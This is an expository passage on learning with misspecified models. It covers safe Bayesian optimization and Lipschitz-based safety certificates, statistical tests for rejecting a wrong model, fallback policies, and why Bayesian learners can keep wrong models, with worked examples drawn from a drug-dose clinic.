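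In practice, nobody knows the correct $B$. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways to characterise the norm and found none that turns an engineer's knowledge of a system into a numerical upper bound. Data alone can't guarantee such a bound, because $f$ could always have a sharp dip between the settings tried so far. A follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), concludes that it is currently impossible to ensure SafeOpt's safety in practice as long as it depends on such a bound.

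Other researchers try to estimate the norm anyway. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates it from the learner's own data. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) adds statistical guarantees for the estimate and reports good results on simulators and a real inverted pendulum. Estimating the norm removes the need to guess $B$, but *PACSBO* still assumes that the kernel's class of functions contains $f$. Other recent work, such as *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), keeps the stronger assumption that the norm is known.

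### Separating safety from the model

The repair that Fiedler and colleagues propose, LoSBO, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety rule. After measuring a value $y$ at setting $x'$, the learner certifies every setting $x$ with

$$y-E-L\,|x-x'|\ \ge\ h,$$

where $E$ is the largest possible measurement error. The proof takes one line. The true value at $x'$ is at least $y-E$, and it can fall by at most $L|x-x'|$ on the way to $x$. The Gaussian process only decides which certified setting to try next. If it is wrong, the learner may search badly, but it won't try an unsafe setting.

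Suppose a safety score must stay above 0.5, measurement error is at most $E=0.02$, and the score can change by at most $L=0.3$ per milligram of a drug. If both bounds are correct, a measured score of 0.64 certifies all doses within $(0.64-0.02-0.5)/0.3=0.4$ milligrams of the tested dose. But if the score can actually change by 0.6 per milligram, it could be as low as 0.38 at the edge of that range.

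The experiments didn't test that weakness, because Fiedler and colleagues calculated $L$ from the true functions and added 10%, and in that case the proof already guarantees zero violations. LoSBO's good performance is more informative, since no theory guarantees that it explores well. The main argument for LoSBO is that engineers can often judge how fast a quantity changes, while the norm has no such everyday meaning. But *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that finding a valid $L$ isn't trivial in practice. Estimating $L$ from trials doesn't solve this when every trial must be safe, because the learner would have to run those trials safely before it knew $L$.

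### Models that are nearly right

An analyst might instead accept that the model is wrong and allow for the error. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, assume that $f$ is within $\varepsilon$ of some function with a norm of at most $B$. They show that after $t$ observations, misspecification shifts the fitted mean at $x$ by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt t}{\sqrt\lambda}\,\sigma_t(x),$$

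where $\lambda$ is the noise variance that the model assumes. If $\varepsilon$ is known, the learner can widen its band by this amount. Its regret due to misspecification is then of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\gamma_T}\,T$, where $\gamma_T$ measures how much $T$ observations can reveal about the function. For linear models $\gamma_T$ is about $d$, up to a logarithm, which gives the familiar $\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T$.

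A safety rule could also use the wider band if it subtracted a further $\varepsilon$ for the gap between $f$ and its approximation. But the learner might then have to withdraw certificates as it gathers data, because the band can widen. For example, if $\varepsilon=0.02$, $\lambda=1$ and $\sigma_t$ stays at 0.1 in one setting because all the new data come from elsewhere, the band there widens by 0.02 after 100 observations and by 0.2 after 10,000.

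When $\varepsilon$ is unknown, Bogunovic and Krause achieve the same growth rate of regret with a different algorithm, which eliminates actions using confidence bands that may be invalid. The algorithm may eliminate the best action, but a nearly optimal one always remains, which is enough for low regret. Fiedler and colleagues point out that this doesn't help with safety, because the algorithm may try unsafe actions along the way.

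According to *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if the kernel is too simple, the guarantee applies to the best approximation in its class, and the real system may behave differently. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) shows that safety can still hold with a wrong model if the model's worst-case prediction is at least as bad as the true outcome.

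The direction of the error matters as well as its size. In the original clinic, a line fitted to doses 1 and 3 underestimates the benefit of dose 2 by 0.55. This reduces the learner's reward but can't lead it to certify dose 2 wrongly. If the benefits are instead 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7, the line overestimates dose 2 by the same amount, and the learner could certify a harmful dose. A safety test can therefore check only for overestimates and use its whole error budget on them.

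### Testing during normal operation

Solowjow and Trimpe (2019), in *Event-triggered Learning*, test a model without needing a failure as evidence. In their setting, a sensor reports the state of a machine to a remote computer. To reduce communication, the computer predicts the state from a model. The sensor makes the same predictions and transmits the true state only when the prediction error reaches a limit. A wrong model usually changes how often the sensor transmits.

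The test compares the average of the last $n$ intervals between transmissions, $\bar\tau$, with the average $\hat\tau$ from $m$ simulated intervals under the model. The learner rejects the model and collects data for a new one if

$$|\bar\tau-\hat\tau|\ \ge\ \tau_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{2nm}\,\ln\frac2\delta},$$

where $\tau_{\max}$ is the longest interval the system allows. If the model is right, the probability of a false alarm is at most $\delta$ per test. The guarantee requires independent intervals, which the system provides because each transmission resets the prediction error to zero.

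In one simulation, the machine's state shrank by 10% at each step, apart from noise, while the model had it shrinking by 20%. The model implied an average of 28.6 steps between transmissions, but the first 300 transmissions took 4,961 steps, an average of about 16.5. With $\delta=5\%$ and $\tau_{\max}=100$, the gap of 12.1 steps exceeded the threshold of about 7.9, so the test rejected the model. About 126 transmissions, or 2,100 steps, would have been enough to reject it with a gap of that size. Solowjow and Trimpe then gave the learner the true model, so the simulation tests detection but not relearning.

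Some wrong models imply nearly the right average interval. In another example, the model greatly overstated how fast the state shrinks but also overstated the noise, and the two errors cancelled. A second version of the test, which compares the whole distribution of intervals, easily detected this model with 10,000 intervals.

The false-alarm guarantee covers only one test at a time, so a learner that tests repeatedly needs to divide its allowed false-alarm probability among the tests. Solowjow and Trimpe give no bound on misses or on the detection delay. The delay would be a serious problem for a strict safety constraint, because at a violation probability of 0.02 per step, a delay of 4,961 steps would mean about 99 violations.

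The statistic also measures how far the model departs from the data, not how much harm the mismatch causes. In an example with incomplete measurements, correcting the model increased communication, because the sensor's estimates followed the true state more closely and so differed from the predictions more often. Solowjow and Trimpe suggest choosing the monitored signal to suit the problem. For safety, a natural choice would be the system's distance from its limit, since near misses can reveal a dangerous model before it causes a violation.

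### What makes a fallback safe?

The bound on violations includes the term $q_0T$ for the fallback, and a learner can't use the rejected model to show that $q_0$ is small. If SafeOpt's value of $B$ was too low, every certificate based on it is in doubt. The learner can still fall back on its initial safe settings, or on settings it has measured often enough to judge without the model, but it shouldn't use settings that it certified and never tried.

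A fallback policy's own record is better evidence. If the policy has gone $n$ independent rounds without a violation, the learner can be 95% confident that its violation probability is below about $3/n$. After 3,000 such rounds, that limit is 0.1%, which is still weak for a long deployment because it allows an average of up to 1,000 violations per million rounds. The record is useful only if conditions haven't changed since.

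*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that no policy can be certified as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown system. The learner therefore needs a fallback whose safety rests on different assumptions from those the test has just rejected.

The learner also has to be able to reach the fallback safely. In a bandit problem it can switch in the next round, but a robot moving fast may not be able to stop without falling. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) addresses this by restricting the learner to trajectories that very probably stay safe and end where the system can reset. The safety limits come from a fitted model, though, so if its assumptions are wrong, the route back may be unsafe too.

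*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) presents ACoFi, a method that switches from the policy performing the task to a more cautious one when the predicted safety margin is too uncertain. It switches more readily after errors. In the long run, the task policy's actions breach the margin in at most a user-chosen share of steps. At 1%, that could be 10,000 breaches in a million steps. A breach is not necessarily a failure, since recovery may still be possible. But the margin comes from a learned approximation, and ACoFi doesn't certify that the cautious policy is safe.

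### When a false alarm does harm

A false rejection can cause a violation if switching is risky. An emergency stop can damage a machine, and a patient may react badly to a sudden change of drug. Relearning after a false rejection adds risk, because the learner may have to depart from normal operation to collect informative data.

Fiedler and colleagues note that false alarms can occur even under LoSBO. If a setting's true value is just above the threshold, measurement error can push the reading below it, and the operator may stop the system even though the setting is safe. They suggest doubling $E$ to prevent this. In the drug example, that would reduce the certified range from 0.4 to 0.33 milligrams.

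A stricter test reduces false alarms but takes longer to reject a harmful model. Suppose each switch to the fallback has a 1% chance of causing a violation, and the learner tests its model 1,000 times, returning to the model after each false alarm. If the model is correct, a 5% false-alarm rate leads to an expected 50 switches and 0.5 violations. A 0.1% rate reduces these to one switch and 0.01 violations.

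In a test like Solowjow and Trimpe's, the number of observations needed to detect a given gap is proportional to $\ln(2/\delta)$, so the stricter test takes about twice as long. If the detection delay rises from 200 rounds to 412, a harmful model causes an expected 8.2 violations instead of 4. With these numbers, the stricter test is better only if the model has less than about a 10% chance of being harmful. A safer way of switching would reduce the harm from false alarms, so the learner could use the more sensitive test.

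## Why do some Bayesian learners never give up a wrong model?

A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis in its model class a prior probability. When new data arrive, it multiplies each prior by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, then rescales the results to add up to one. Because of the rescaling, Bayes' rule can shift probability among the hypotheses in the class but can't reject the class itself. A hypothesis outside the class starts with a probability of zero and stays there.

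Suppose a learner considers only two values for the probability that dose 2 benefits a patient, 0.25 and 0.40, and gives them equal weight. The true probability is 0.80, so about 80 of the next 100 patients on that dose should benefit. If 80 do, the odds in favour of 0.40 are more than $10^{14}$ to 1. The learner is then practically certain of 0.40, although the chance of 80 or more patients benefiting would be less than one in $10^{15}$ if 0.40 were correct.

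Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, with independent data from a fixed source, a Bayesian's belief concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a yes-or-no outcome with true probability $p$ and predicted probability $q$, it is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=p\ln\frac pq+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

This is the average amount by which each observation raises the true hypothesis's log-likelihood relative to the other's. It is 0.33 for the prediction of 0.40 and 0.67 for the prediction of 0.25. When the learner chooses among several actions, the relevant distance is an average over those actions, weighted by how often the learner takes each one. Which hypothesis is closest therefore depends partly on the learner's behaviour.

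### A belief that confirms itself

Take the clinic with true benefits of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3, and a Bayesian learner that considers two straight lines:

| | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Learner picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True benefit | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.30 | |
| Rising line | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | dose 3 |
| Falling line | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | dose 1 |

Each line is exactly right about the dose it recommends. The learner starts with equal weight on both lines and chooses dose 3, where the data favour the rising line. The more it believes that line, the more strongly it prefers dose 3. If the first three patients don't benefit, which happens 34% of the time, the learner moves to dose 1, where the data favour the falling line. It never tries dose 2, because any mixture of the two lines is another line, which is highest at one end.

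Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. The learner's actions are optimal given its belief, and its belief exactly predicts the results of those actions. The weaker Berk–Nash equilibrium only requires the belief to fit those results as well as any hypothesis in the class. In the clinic, the learner loses 0.5 a round at dose 3 or 0.6 at dose 1, and it sees no data that would justify changing.

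### A learner with a rival model

Ba (2021), in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, studies whether a wrong model can survive when the learner has an alternative. A model in this framework is a finite set of hypotheses with a prior over them, so it corresponds to a model class. The learner acts on one class $\mathcal F$ and compares it with a rival $\mathcal G$. After each round it calculates the Bayes factor, which is the probability of all the data so far under the rival, divided by their probability under the current class:

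$$\lambda_t=\frac{\sum_{g\in\mathcal G}\pi(g)\prod_{s\le t}g(y_s\mid a_s)}{\sum_{f\in\mathcal F}\pi(f)\prod_{s\le t}f(y_s\mid a_s)}.$$

Here $y_s$ is the outcome of action $a_s$, and $\pi$ is the prior within each class. The learner switches to the rival when $\lambda_t$ exceeds a threshold $\alpha>1$, and switches back if $\lambda_t$ later falls below $1/\alpha$. Between switches, it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes the action that looks best under its current class. It doesn't experiment to find out which class is better.

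Suppose the current class is a single line that predicts benefit probabilities of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 for doses 1, 2 and 3, and the rival predicts the true probabilities, 0.20, 0.80 and 0.30. The two agree about dose 3, so while the learner gives only that dose, the Bayes factor stays at 1, however many patients it treats. But if the clinic runs out of dose 3, the learner gives dose 2, which is second best according to the line. Each patient who benefits then multiplies the Bayes factor by $0.8/0.25=3.2$, and each one who doesn't multiplies it by $0.2/0.75\approx0.27$. If the first five patients on dose 2 all benefit except the third, the Bayes factor goes to 3.2, 10.2, 2.7, 8.7 and 28.0. With a threshold of 20, the learner switches after the fifth patient. It would then switch back only after five failures in a row on dose 2.

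### Which models persist?

Ba calls a model persistent against a given rival if, with positive probability, the learner eventually stops switching and keeps that model. A model is globally robust if it persists against every rival, whatever the rival's prior. It is locally robust if it persists against rivals with nearly the same predictions and prior.

The main theorem is that a model is globally robust for at least one prior exactly when it has an absorbing self-confirming equilibrium. An equilibrium is absorbing if a learner that used only this model would, with positive probability, eventually take only the equilibrium's actions. This holds whenever every other action looks strictly worse under the equilibrium belief. The theorem applies when the world doesn't change and no hypothesis rules out an outcome that can happen.

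The condition doesn't mention $\alpha$, so making the learner more reluctant to switch can't save a model that lacks such an equilibrium. Surprisingly, the condition for local robustness is the same, because if a model's predictions are wrong for actions the learner keeps taking, a rival can improve on them by moving each prediction slightly towards the truth. Moving the line's prediction for dose 2 just 1% of the way to the truth, from 0.25 to 0.2555, pushes the Bayes factor past 20 after about 190 patients on that dose.

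This changes if the learner considers only rival models of a particular form. For example, a learner that compares its line only with other lines may keep it permanently, even if the line doesn't fit the data exactly. Ba shows that a Berk–Nash equilibrium can then be enough for the learner to keep its model, provided that the recommended action is strictly best and no nearby model of the permitted form fits better in a slightly strengthened sense.

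A second theorem gives the priors for which a model is globally robust. It assumes that any two hypotheses in the class make different predictions for every action, and that each absorbing equilibrium makes all other actions look strictly worse. Let $C$ be the set of hypotheses that support such an equilibrium. The model is then globally robust at a given prior if and only if $C$ isn't empty and

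$$\pi(C)\ge\frac1\alpha.$$

In the clinic with two lines, both lines belong to $C$, so its prior weight is always 1. This wrong model class is therefore globally robust at every prior and every threshold above 1. For example, the threshold might be 20, with equal prior weight on the two lines. While the learner gives only dose 3, the rising line gives the data the same probability as the truth does, so the learner's model gives the data at least half that probability. Even a rival model that matches the truth exactly then can't get a Bayes factor above 2, which is well below the threshold.

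A correct model class can do worse. Suppose it contains 100 distinct and equally likely hypotheses, one of them true. If only the true one supports an equilibrium, $\pi(C)$ is 1%, which is below $1/20$. A rival containing only the true hypothesis reaches a Bayes factor close to 100 and replaces the original class. That switch is harmless, but a wrong model can also replace a correct one. In one of Ba's applications, readers choose among left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning news outlets in a politically balanced world. Some readers start with a correct model that allows for a left-wing, balanced or right-wing world. The rival omits the balanced world and underestimates media bias. Under the rival, each partisan outlet reports exactly what its followers expect. If the balanced world's prior weight in the correct model is below $1/\alpha$, these readers have a positive probability of switching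 to the rival and never returning.

A model is robust if it has any positive probability of surviving, however small. The theorems show which wrong models can last, but not how often they do.

### The overconfident artist

Ba uses the same results to explain why overconfidence might last longer than underconfidence. In the example, an artist chooses an effort $a$ of 0, 1 or 2, at a cost of $a(a+0.5)$. Average sales are $(a+b)\,\omega$, where $b$ is talent and $\omega$ is the demand for art. The true values are $b=1$ and $\omega=2$, so the best effort is 1, which earns an average profit of 2.5. The artist is certain about his talent, though he may be wrong, and he estimates demand from his sales.

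If he believes his talent is 2, an effort of 1 brings sales of 4, so he infers a demand of $4/3$. At that demand, making no effort seems best. His sales then fall to 2, so he lowers his estimate of demand to 1, which makes no effort look even better. He loses 0.5 a round but never sees evidence against his belief, because it now predicts his sales exactly.

If a learner believes his talent is 0, sales of 4 at an effort of 1 suggest to him that demand is 4, so he raises his effort to 2. Sales of 6 at that effort suggest a demand of only 3, which makes an effort of 1 look better. No single value of demand fits both results, so whenever he changes his effort, the evidence for a rival model with the right talent grows relative to the evidence for his own. He eventually gives up the belief that he has no talent, whatever the threshold for switching.

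In the general version, effort matters more when demand is high but does not matter more when talent is high. Every level of overconfidence is then locally robust, while underconfidence is locally robust only at some levels. But a persistent error needn't be harmful. With the numbers above, an artist who believes his talent is any value between $1/7$ and $5/3$ can still settle on the right effort, 1, because his error about demand offsets his error about talent.

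An earlier version of the paper, *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), applies the theory to investors. Extreme pessimists stay out of the stock market, so they see nothing that contradicts their beliefs. Extreme optimists trade and gradually learn what the market is like. In both applications, an error lasts when it keeps the learner from seeing the evidence against it.

### What a higher threshold does

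The threshold $\alpha$ limits the chance of abandoning a correct model. If the current class contains only the true hypothesis, the Bayes factor is a test martingale, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever exceeds $\alpha$ is at most $1/\alpha$. If the true hypothesis holds only a share $p$ of the prior within its class, the bound rises to $1/(p\alpha)$. This bound is useless when $p \le 1/\alpha$, which is also where Ba's prior condition begins to fail.

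When the model is wrong, the delay depends on how fast the evidence grows. In the example with the line and the true benefits, the logarithm of the Bayes factor grows by an average of 0.67 per patient on dose 2:

| Threshold $\alpha$ | False switch, true hypothesis alone | False switch, $p=25\%$ | Patients on dose 2 before leaving the line | Rounds, if 1% of patients get dose 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
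| 5 | at most 20% | at most 80% | 2.4 | 240 |
| 20 | at most 5% | at most 20% | 4.5 | 450 |
| 100 | at most 1% | at most 4% | 6.9 | 690 |
| 1,000 | at most 0.1% | at most 0.4% | 10.4 | 1,040 |

Raising the threshold from 20 to 1,000 lowers this bound on false switches by a factor of 50 but only slightly more than doubles the delay. A learner that keeps exploring can therefore tolerate the delay of a high threshold.

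The number of rivals matters too, because each one is another chance for a false switch. Ba gives an example with $K$ equally likely outcomes and $K$ rivals, each of which favours a different outcome. With 22 outcomes, the first observation makes one of the rivals about 21 times as likely as the true model, so a learner with a threshold of 20 is certain to switch. The learner then takes the action that is best under the rival, but all the models make the same predictions about that action, so it sees no evidence that would make it switch back. A learner with many rivals therefore needs a higher threshold, just as one that runs many tests needs a smaller error budget for each.

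### Rules that don't need a better-fitting rival

Ba's learner can't leave its model until a rival fits the data better. Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, describes an agent that starts to doubt its prior when something very unlikely happens. It follows Bayes' rule as long as each new piece of information had a probability above some threshold. Otherwise, it updates a prior over priors by Bayes' rule and adopts whichever prior now has the most weight.

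Suppose the threshold is 1% and the clinic receives a report that five out of five patients benefited from dose 2. If the line were correct, the probability of this would be $0.25^5\approx0.1\%$, so the agent reconsiders. If the line had 95% of the weight in its prior over priors and the true benefits had 5%, the updated odds are about 18 to 1 in favour of the true benefits, so the agent switches. If the line had 99.9%, the agent would reconsider but keep the line.

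A threshold on probability is problematic because detailed information is always improbable. Any exact sequence of seven tosses of a fair coin has a probability below 1%, so an agent that received the whole sequence at once would doubt a good model. A Bayes factor avoids this problem by comparing the model with a rival, which also assigns the sequence a low probability.

In game theory, Dean Foster and Peyton Young used tests to solve a problem that perfectly rational learners can fail to solve. Each player in a repeated game tries to predict the others, whose behaviour changes as they learn. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning* (Young, 2016) summarises a theorem for rational players who don't know each other's payoffs. If the payoffs come from a continuous range, there is a positive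 probability that some player never learns to predict the others and that play never converges to a Nash equilibrium. If the range is narrow enough, this is certain.

Foster and Young's players use a simpler procedure:

1. Pick a model of the opponent at random, in the form of a fixed probability for each action.
2. Play a near-best response to it, with some randomness.
3. In each round, start a test with probability $1/s$.
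4. During a test, record the opponent's actions for $s$ rounds. If their frequencies differ from the model by more than a tolerance $\tau$, return to step 1. Otherwise, keep the model.

For any finite game and any $\epsilon>0$, a large enough $s$ and a small enough $\tau$ keep play within $\epsilon$ of an equilibrium in at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of rounds. If the players raise $s$ and lower $\tau$ slowly enough, their behaviour converges in probability to the set of Nash equilibria. Players who need to predict their opponents also learn to do so almost correctly, according to the abstract of Foster and Young's working paper, *Learning Hypothesis Testing and Nash Equilibrium* (2002).

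The procedure works because players rarely reject models that are nearly right, but soon reject the others and draw again. Suppose a player expects heads half the time and allows a difference of 0.1 in the share of heads. With $s=400$, a correct model fails a test less than 0.01% of the time, but if the opponent actually plays heads 80% of the time, the player's model almost always fails. Detecting the error takes about 800 rounds, half of them spent waiting for a test to start. Finding suitable models can take much longer. If a random draw has a 1% chance of being close enough for each of two players, only about one pair of draws in 10,000 suits both. The theorems describe long-run behavior and don't guarantee a fast search.

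How players choose a replacement model also affects their long-run behavior. *Learning to Forgive* (Norman, 2006) assumes that a new model is usually close to the rejected one. Two patient players then spend most of their time near efficient equilibria in which an occasional mistake doesn't end cooperation.

### Better predictions or better actions?

A model that fits better can lead to a worse action. In Banerjee and Gopalan's example, the true rewards are 20 and 18, and the model always predicts a ratio of 3 to 1. If 90% of the data come from the first action, the fitted predictions are about 20.4 and 6.8. A rival model that predicts 18.5 and 19.5 has less than half the root mean square error, but it ranks the second action higher. A learner that chose between the models by fit would therefore pick the rival and lose 2 in reward each round.

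Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023), in *Which misspecifications persist?*, instead study an evolutionary process in which each generation learns from data that the previous one produced, and models that lead to more rewarding actions become more common. An equilibrium can then resist a mutation to a better-fitting model if the mutation lowers rewards, so a useful wrong model can persist. According to Ba, they also find that a self-confirming equilibrium resists every mutation they consider, because each mutation enlarges the old model and so still allows the old behaviour. This means that a harmful wrong model can persist too.

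A learner that doubts its model can hedge instead of switching. The agent in Lanzani, *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, hedges against the possibility that its set of models omits the truth, but does so less when a model explains past observations well. In a clinic that gives only dose 3, the line explains every observation, so the agent's concern would fade even though it is needed there.

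### Should a Bayesian check the model from outside?

Statisticians disagree about whether a Bayesian needs a separate procedure for rejecting models. George Box argued in 1980 that one is needed, because estimation and criticism are different tasks. Bayes' rule handles estimation once a model has been chosen, but criticising the model requires a significance test of how surprising the data are under the model as a whole.

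Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi defend a similar division in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010). A contributor to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) explains that Gelman wants statisticians to build models with Bayesian methods and then try to falsify and modify them.

One way to do this is to simulate new data from the fitted model and compare them with the real data. In the clinic with equal numbers on each dose, this reveals the same gap at dose 2 as Hausman's comparison, where the line gives 0.43 but the real average is 0.80. The statistician doesn't need a rival model to find the gap, and its location suggests trying a curve that peaks in the middle. However, the check tends to reject too rarely because it uses the same data that determined the fit.

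Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, argues that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. Even if a line has accurately predicted thousands of results on dose 3, its prediction for dose 2 has not been severely tested, because those results would have looked the same whether the benefit of dose 2 was 0.25 or 0.80.

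Bayesians usually reply that the learner should have used a broader prior. If the prior gives some weight to curves, the learner can move away from lines by Bayes' rule alone. This takes little data. With a prior weight of 1% on the true benefits and the rest on the line, the odds become even after about seven patients on dose 2. With a weight of one in a million, it takes about 21. Computation can be a much bigger obstacle, since a prior over which of 50 features matter has to cover more than $10^{15}$ combinations.

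A larger prior doesn't guarantee that the learner collects the necessary data. If the prior puts 1% on the true benefits, dose 2 has an expected benefit of about 0.26, still below the 0.30 of dose 3. A learner that considers only the next patient will never try it. One that plans ahead might give it to ten patients. This loses about 0.5 in total if the line is right, but gains 0.5 for every later patient if it's wrong, so the trial is worthwhile if more than about 100 patients remain. Planning ahead wouldn't have helped with the original prior, because a learner that is certain of the line expects to learn nothing from the trial. The best argument for enlarging the prior is that it can give a learner that plans ahead a reason to try dose 2, which a check on existing data can't do.

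The reply is weakest when nobody has thought of the right hypothesis yet. Ba cites Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian decision theory, who thought the theory reasonable only for "modest little worlds". A learner that later discovers a new hypothesis has to assign it some probability. Under a rule called reverse Bayesianism, it does this while keeping the relative odds of the old hypotheses the same. If two lines have probabilities of 60% and 40% and a newly discovered curve gets 10%, the lines go to 54% and 36%. In an experiment by Becker, Sofianos and Trautmann, participants didn't systematically depart from this rule when the new situation contained elements of the old one. The rule doesn't supply the new hypothesis or its probability, though a failed check can at least suggest where to look for one.

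Bayesians also object that switching models is incoherent, because it exposes the learner to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to it but together guarantee a loss. Suppose the learner is certain of the line now but will adopt the true benefits if the next five patients on dose 2 all benefit. For 0.25, it sells a bookmaker a bet that pays 1 if the sixth patient also benefits and is cancelled unless the first five do. If all five benefit, the learner now values the bet at 0.80 and buys it back at that price, losing 0.55. The bookmaker can turn this into a certain profit by placing a side bet on whether the five will benefit.

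The guaranteed loss is the price gap times the probability the learner assigned to the switch, which is $0.55\times0.001\approx0.0005$. Weinstein (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, proves more generally that a decision-maker who almost always follows Bayes' rule is exposed only to small Dutch books. Coherence is therefore a good argument against frequent switching but a weak one against rare switching. It also doesn't establish that Bayes' rule performs best when the model is wrong, and Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, show that some other ways of updating can then do better. In the clinic, a learner that stays coherent by keeping the line and giving only dose 3 loses 0.5 on every patient.
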